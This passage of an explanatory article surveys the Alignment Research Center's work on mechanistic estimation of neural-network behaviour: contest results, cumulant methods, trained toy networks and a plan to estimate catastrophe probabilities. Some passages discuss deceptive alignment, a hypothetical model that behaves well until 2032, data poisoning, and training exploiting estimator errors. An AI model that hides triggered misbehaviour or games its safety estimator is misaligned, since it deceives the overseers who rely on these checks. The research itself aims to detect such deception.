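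*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes one of the most thorough attempts to beat sampling without using it. The program tracked means, covariances and a compressed version of the third cumulants, and applied corrections learned from 499,000 random networks. Pepper concluded that such a method could not yet beat running the network.

The main obstacle was that tracking the third cumulants in full would have taken between 1.4 and 3.4 times the compute budget, while the compressed version lost much of the information in deep layers. To see how well the method could do in the best case, Pepper also gave it the true means and covariances at every layer. Its error was then 4.7 times lower than that of a good sampling method with the same number of operations. So means and covariances contain enough information to beat sampling, but Pepper had no way to keep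 them accurate through 32 layers within the budget.

The most successful published entries used carefully placed test inputs instead of random ones. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) uses a known arrangement of points on a sphere. In two dimensions, a horizontal and a vertical axis form one perpendicular pair and the two diagonals form another, with each axis at 45 degrees to both axes in the other pair. In 256 dimensions, we can build 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, and axes from different sets meet at about 86 degrees. The ends of these axes give 66,048 points, which cover the sphere far more evenly than random points would.

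| Phase 1 method (width 256, 32 layers) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Pepper's program, using about 14% of the budget | 150 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Good sampling method with as many operations as Pepper's | 38 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Random sampling with about the full budget | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| skye_nygaard's evenly placed points | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

Several other teams built the same arrangement or a close variant. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that one of them proved that, in an idealized, infinitely wide network with 32 layers, no other fixed set of the same number of points, with no negative weights, can do more than about 0.02% better. To improve much further, a method would have to use negative weights or adapt its points to the particular network.

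Cumulants were still useful for correcting samples. One team estimated the average values in the ninth layer mechanistically, compared them with the averages from its sample, and used the difference to adjust the final answer. This reduced the squared error by 17.6%. In a separate entry, the same team improved how the algorithm summarizes fourth cumulants and cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of the evenly placed points.

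The contest allowed enough computation to favour sampling. Tracking only means and covariances takes about as many operations as 2n runs of a network of width n, or 512 runs at width 256. When jamesrahenry compared this method with sampling using equal computation, the two did about equally well on networks of the Phase 1 shape. But the contest allowed more than a hundred times as many runs. Extra runs steadily reduce sampling error, but not the error from ignoring higher cumulants. In the same comparison, the depth at which sampling caught up rose with width, from less than 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024.

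The published entries aren't a representative sample. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a public explanation. The top entry on the public scoreboard after the final check had an error of 0.36 × 10⁻⁷, about 18 times lower than random sampling, and its method was still unpublished in August. However, the organizers reported that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling.

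They therefore made the networks wider and shallower for the second round, to give cumulant methods a better chance. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16 layers, lowering the depth-to-width ratio from 1/8 to 1/64. The budget again allowed about 65,000 runs.

One Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), took 75% of its estimate from covariance propagation and 25% from sampling. On the public test networks, this reduced the error of its baseline by 24.85%. A short calculation shows why such a mixture can help. Suppose the two errors are independent and sampling's squared error is three times as large as the other method's. Relative to the better method, the squared error of the mixture is

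0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75

This is a reduction of 25%, even though the mixture includes the less accurate method.

Phase 2, which offered $100,000 in prizes, closed on 17 October. The planned split was $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 for the three best scores, and $20,000 for the entry whose ideas most advance ARC's research. AIcrowd ranks the teams by running each team's chosen program on networks that nobody has seen. A contestant on its forum said the winners would be announced on 15 November, but AIcrowd doesn't appear to have published a final ranking by early December.

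The Phase 1 results don't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that a good mechanistic estimator exists, but they make it harder to believe that cumulant propagation is that estimator for deep networks. The principle also has to cover the more sophisticated sampling methods that did so well. If a program randomly rotates the 66,048 points before using them, its estimate is a function of the random rotation. We can treat the program itself as M, and the principle then requires a mechanistic method that does as well as one run of the program in about the same time. No published Phase 1 method came close to this at 32 layers.

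### A failed substitute for the definition

While the contest was running, ARC also looked for a way to do without the informal word "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempt and why it failed.

The idea was to require slightly more than matching sampling. With N runs, sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/N. If we add up these errors for every N, we get

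1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which grows without limit. If the errors shrink only a little faster, for example like 1/(N (ln N)²), the sum is finite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves a finite sum. Researchers could then search for any estimator with this property and hope that the ones they found would be mechanistic. The property is purely mathematical, so they could also give the search to AI systems, which work much better with a precise goal.

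ARC found mechanistic estimators with a finite sum for several problems, including random logical formulas. But after about six months of work, just before ARC planned to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture that counts only how often an estimator looks up values of a random function. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean. The main conjecture, which counts all computation, is very likely false as well.

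Non-mechanistic methods could also pass the test. Averaging over evenly placed sample points often achieves a finite sum too, but ARC doesn't consider this method mechanistic because it still relies on the tested inputs being representative. A search for estimators with this property could therefore have found better ways of sampling instead.

Hilton and colleagues consider the result a small setback for the matching sampling principle, since the counterexample doesn't apply to it. They are less hopeful about finding any simple formal substitute for the principle. The project took about a person-year, and they now think it was a mistake to spend that much effort on a formal problem that AI systems would probably soon be able to solve. ARC has since moved more of its effort to conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

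## Trained networks and real data

ARC's algorithms can beat sampling on wide networks with random weights because the high-order cumulants they drop are small there. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, even if it changes each weight only slightly.

Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden neurons, and its inputs include four independent standard Gaussians, x₁ to x₄. Each neuron's output includes the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ with a coefficient of +0.01 or −0.01. The network sums these outputs using weights that are also +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs of the weights are random, the product terms mostly cancel, and the product appears in the sum with a coefficient of about 0.01. If training gives each weight the same sign as its neuron's coefficient, the coefficient in the sum becomes 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

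Suppose that small further adjustments cancel everything else, so that the sum is exactly x₁x₂x₃x₄. Its mean is 0, its variance is 1 and its third cumulant is 0, as for a standard Gaussian, but its fourth cumulant is 78. If the network then applies ReLU, an algorithm that tracks the first three cumulants perfectly and drops the rest predicts an average of 0.399. The true average is 0.203, and a few hundred random inputs would reveal the error.

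The Alignment Research Center suspects that the estimator needs advice about which high-order cumulants to track, and that another algorithm could update this advice after every training step. But even mild structure is hard to handle. In 2025, the center believed it could solve the half-space problem for random directions that favour a single axis, but it had no general solution for directions with more complicated correlations or directions chosen by a learning algorithm.

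### Training only the output weights

ARC's first serious work on trained networks concerned a network with one very wide hidden layer:

f(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x) + …

Here φ is the activation function. The first-layer weights wᵢ are random and stay fixed, while training changes the output weights vᵢ. A final activation function turns f into the network's output. The hidden neurons can't learn features, so in this respect the network resembles one in the lazy regime.

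The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants an estimator that, given a suitable explanation, matches sampling for every choice of output weights. It also wants an algorithm that builds this explanation from the record of training. Carrying low-order cumulants through the hidden layer won't work, because some choices of output weights make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and uses the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. For n inputs, the coefficients form a list of n numbers for degree 1, an n × n table for degree 2, an n × n × n table for degree 3, and so on.

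The estimator calculates the cumulants of f from these tables. For example, if f = ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₁x₂, then

variance = a² + b² + c²

third cumulant = 6abc

The third cumulant combines all three coefficients because the term cx₁x₂ shares one input with each of the other two terms. In general, each cumulant of f is a sum over all the ways of linking copies of the tables through shared inputs. Mathematicians call each linked set a tensor network.

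ARC has solved the storage problem. The explanation can contain roughly as many numbers as there are output weights, so with 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons it has room for the degree-3 table's 100³ entries. ARC finds that all the necessary tables fit as long as the hidden neurons outnumber the samples the explanation must compete with. It also believes an algorithm could learn the tables during training. This is plausible because the first layer never changes, so each coefficient is a fixed weighted sum of the output weights.

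Adding up the tensor networks is harder because there are infinitely many of them. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can add up enough of them by brute force in the time available. If the hidden layer is large but not enormous, the estimator needs faster methods and a way to recognize which networks are negligible. As of 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had only partly solved this problem. In 2026, ARC said it was studying tensor networks in their own right, partly because they seem to be needed for harder MLPs.

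Even a complete solution would cover only a narrow case, because developers normally train every layer and hidden layers are often about as wide as the input. ARC also doesn't know whether such a complicated algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Another approach is to study networks that are fully trained but tiny. ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for attempts to fully understand neural networks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

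These networks read one number x at a time and update a list of hidden neurons h:

new h = ReLU(Wh + ux)

After the network reads the last number, a third set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the network outputs the position with the highest score. With two neurons and two numbers, W has 4 entries, u has 2 and the scoring matrix has 4, for a total of 10 parameters.

ARC built a perfect version of this network by hand. At each step, the first neuron adds the input number and the second subtracts it. Each neuron also subtracts its own previous value and adds the other's. Given 3 and then 1, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. After the second, they hold ReLU(−3 + 1) = 0 and ReLU(3 − 1) = 2. The network thus compares the numbers by subtraction, and the active neuron indicates which is smaller.

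The trained version does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, we only need to know which coefficient is larger to see that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. This slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers and leaves two thin wedges of wrong answers, with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the predicted error rate is

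1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This estimate is very close to the measured rate. ARC calculated it in a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. Surprise accounting gives about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied, and thinks 40 bits is plausibly low enough.

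The same method soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between regions.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Hand-built version | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Complete, and far cheaper than sampling |
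| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Nearly complete, and roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more neurons | Partial, with no competitive estimate |

ARC looked for neurons with recognizable functions in the 432-parameter network. Two of its 16 neurons together track the largest number so far (or zero, if every number is negative). At each step, one neuron stores the previous maximum and the other stores how far the new number exceeds it, so the two values always add up to the current maximum. For the sequence 2, 5, 3, the pair holds 0 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 5 and 0.

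Three more neurons help calculate maxima that leave out one number. These maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, and leaving out any other number doesn't change it. ARC built a network with 22 neurons that calculates all ten of these maxima and is 99% accurate. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't use exactly the same design.

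Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC can't match them to parts of the hand-built network. The descriptions of the first five are approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons. So knowing what some of the neurons do hasn't produced a good estimate of how often the network is right.

By contrast, sampling takes very little compute here. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can do 10,000 runs, or 29 million multiplications, in a fraction of a second. These runs give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC challenges other researchers to match sampling with a mechanistic method. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the method's squared error over many altered networks. ARC would regard success on most of the larger models in the collection as a major breakthrough.

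ARC treats this manual analysis as a warm-up for finding explanations automatically. Matolcsi, who worked on these networks at ARC until January 2025, has said he would be extremely impressed and surprised by a single method that explained several networks doing different tasks. A separate explanation for each network would be much weaker evidence about whether the approach can scale.

### Building the explanation during training

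"Train and explain" is ARC's name for the version of the matching sampling principle in which an algorithm builds the explanation alongside training. The training algorithm starts from a random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. The explaining algorithm receives the same seed, so it can follow every step of training. Its estimates have to match sampling only on average over seeds, so they may be poor for a few training runs.

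If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total cost doubles. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this a small price for avoiding catastrophe, but it would still turn a billion-dollar training run into a two-billion-dollar one. Matolcsi also raises the problem that a company may want to continue training an old model instead of starting again. ARC would then have missed the beginning of training and might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

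Following the training also provides information that the finished weights may not contain. Suppose a type of network behaves like 10,000 coin tosses, so its average output is usually within 0.005 of 0.5. If a training algorithm tries a million such networks and keeps the one with the highest average, that average will be about 0.524. The excess comes entirely from the search, and nothing in the chosen network's structure explains it. An explaining algorithm that tracked the search could report it as the cause.

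The estimator would have to trust that report. ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify, but it would then have to multiply the estimator's allowed time by the number of parameters in the network, which would be hopeless for a model with a trillion parameters.

### Compressing the weights

"Train and explain" doesn't specify what the explanation should contain. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) best guess is a compressed description of the weights, based on two ideas from computer science that ARC's Michael Winer discusses.

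The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A random string of 1,000 bits has a complexity of about 1,000, although it has no structure to explain. Sophistication measures only the structure. For example, if each bit of a string is 1 with probability 0.9, we can compress 1,000 bits to about 470. Nearly all of those 470 bits record which string we have. The only structure is that each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, and given that, the string is a typical random draw.

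ARC hopes to describe trained weights in the same way, as a typical draw from a more structured distribution. In the example with 10,000 hidden neurons, each output weight has the same sign as its neuron's trace. An estimator given this structure could infer that the traces add up, and treat the rest as random. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest separating the weights into a structured part selected by training and a random part, but leave the details to future work.

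A short description can still be useless if it takes too long to run. The program AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, with no human games as training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce all its weights. This description is extremely short, but using it means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that the explanation might need to be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. A program that recreates the weights also resembles a record of how training produced them, but Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand the connection.

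The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that compression works exactly as stated. Its counterexample uses a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. A network first applies this function to its own weights, and the resulting numbers control everything it does afterwards. Those numbers might have an obvious pattern, such as half of them being zero, while the original weights look random. A good description of the weights would then leave out this pattern. ARC might need to compress quantities that the network calculates as it runs, and it hasn't said how to choose them.

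### Facts that no deduction can supply

A network that finds the second-largest number is a purely mathematical object, so in principle mathematics can explain everything it does. A language model's behavior also depends on facts about the world. For example, it predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because a man of that name became president and people wrote about him, and no deduction from the weights can explain why he won the election.

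Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities, and argued in 2025 that they were where ARC's programme was most likely to fail. ARC has to accept some of them without explanation. But if it accepts too many, it could also accept without explanation that a model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, and so could miss deceptive alignment.

Demanding too much explanation is also a problem. Suppose a model encodes, as unrelated facts, that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. An algorithm that looks for the deepest explanation might start rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity. It could keep searching for deeper explanations indefinitely and never reach the parts of the model where deception might be.

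Hilton's more limited goal is a formal theory that works convincingly on neural networks. Matolcsi pointed out that even this theory would have to deal with empirical regularities to cover arbitrary networks. Hilton's later concession about realistic applications rests on the fact that any model that poses a serious alignment problem will have learned from real data.

Hilton and others at ARC found only one exception, which was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs. Another neural network could generate these inputs, which would make the question entirely mathematical. But that network would have to learn from real data to produce realistic inputs, so the same problem would arise for the generator. Hilton still thought that explaining purely mathematical behaviour was at least as hard as the problem of real data, and that solving the mathematical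 problem first would make the other more concrete.

In 2025, ARC's researchers still thought they might have to treat some logical facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, as brute facts. The researcher who returned to ARC in 2026 says that ARC now expects to explain everything a purely computational system does. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, a mechanistic estimator should be able to derive that figure. The explanation can leave out details with no structure behind them, because the estimator can work them out when a question requires it. Brute facts are needed only when the inputs have an unknown distribution.

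### Sampling nature but not the model

In his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer argues that the model needs a mechanistic analysis but the data it receives does not. We can't deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or about relationships, so we have to count. Winer sees no danger in this, because nothing has optimized nature to fool us, whereas training has optimized the model's parameters to look good to us.

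This division can also make estimates more accurate. Suppose an input x is Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean that is 0 but unknown to us, and a model fails whenever x is greater than 3. The true failure rate is 0.135%. If we run the model on 10,000 inputs, we see about 13 failures, so the estimated failure rate has a typical error of 27%. We could instead use the same inputs to estimate the mean, with an error of about 0.01, and then calculate the failure rate from the Gaussian formula. This reduces the typical error in the failure rate to about 3%.

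The improvement depends on what we assume about the inputs. If 1% of them come from a Gaussian three times as wide, the true failure rate is more than twice as high, and measuring the mean more precisely wouldn't show this. Winer accepts that the method needs some prior assumption about the distribution. The inputs to a language model are much harder to describe than a Gaussian.

Winer's distinction still holds in simple cases where the model has absorbed the data. Suppose we count word pairs in a large collection of text and find that "Obama" follows "Barack" 95% of the time. The model's prediction after "Barack" is the result of a computation, so the estimator has to deduce it from the weights. If the model always predicts "Obama" there, its accuracy on that next word is 95%. The fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" is present in both the text and the weights, but the estimator takes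 it only from the text.

ARC also answers the worry that good behaviour could count as a fact about the data. The returning researcher argues that an algorithm should prefer simple facts. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, while the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. A system that learned a simple description of the data would have no reason to include that claim.

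But an estimate based on a simple, true fact can also miss a danger. Hilton's imaginary model behaves well until 2032. If no training document describes events after 2031, an algorithm could learn this as a fact about nature and correctly deduce that the model never misbehaves on such documents. The resulting estimate would be useless for 2032, so developers still have to decide which inputs to prepare for. Low probability estimation is meant to address this by deliberately including a wider range of inputs.

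The distinction is least clear when a model influences its own data. An AI agent that browses the web partly chooses what it reads next, and its users respond to what it tells them. Winer mentions an exception to the claim that nature isn't trying to fool us, which is data poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples in the training data. Text from other AI models raises a similar concern, since training has optimized those models too. If an agent builds a second AI to help it, treating the second AI as part of nature would mean trusting it based on samples, which ARC wants to avoid.

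ARC had spent very little time on real data when Winer wrote. He says that within a few months the problem had gone from one ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of well-defined technical questions. Outside ARC, according to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and others trained small models on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, using low-order cumulants of the input data for each class. This shows summary statistics of real data can be enough for some training, but it doesn't test whether the resulting estimates would reveal a rare failure.

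### From training to a safety estimate

Winer describes how these parts would fit together. An algorithm would detect structure as it forms in the weights during training and turn it into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would combine this advice with a description of the inputs to calculate a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate.

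| Part of the plan | What ARC had in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from the weights | Proofs and successful tests for wide random networks, and results for several simpler random problems |
| Finding structure and turning it into advice | Ideas such as compression, and a partial result for networks with trained output weights |
| Describing real inputs | A plan and simple examples |
| Defining good behaviour | Very little recent work |
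| Detecting good results that come about for the wrong reasons (optional) | No precise conjecture |
| Training against the estimate | A small demonstration, slightly less efficient than ordinary training |

The last step requires an estimator that stays accurate while training optimizes against it. Suppose 1,000 models each have a failure probability of one in a million, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The lowest estimate will probably be more than a thousand times too low. Training compares far more than 1,000 sets of weights, so it could exploit errors that rarely matter otherwise. Winer therefore says the estimator must be adversarially robust. The demonstration by Wu and colleagues doesn't test this, because it used tiny networks and an ordinary measure of error instead of a rare catastrophe.

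Winer considers the definition of good behaviour the most neglected part of the plan. It has to be a precise mathematical function, but it doesn't have to be fast enough to use directly. He favours an AI that follows the user's present preferences on most things and leaves hard questions to the user's future judgment. The AI would have to make the world better according to that judgment, without manipulating the user into approving. Winer expects it will be years before ARC can test methods for this.

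The most urgent gap in the plan is finding structure. Winer would count continued failure at this on simple examples as a red flag. He calls many of ARC's ideas about finding structure half-baked, but thinks good toy examples on simple models of computation would be "a huge win".
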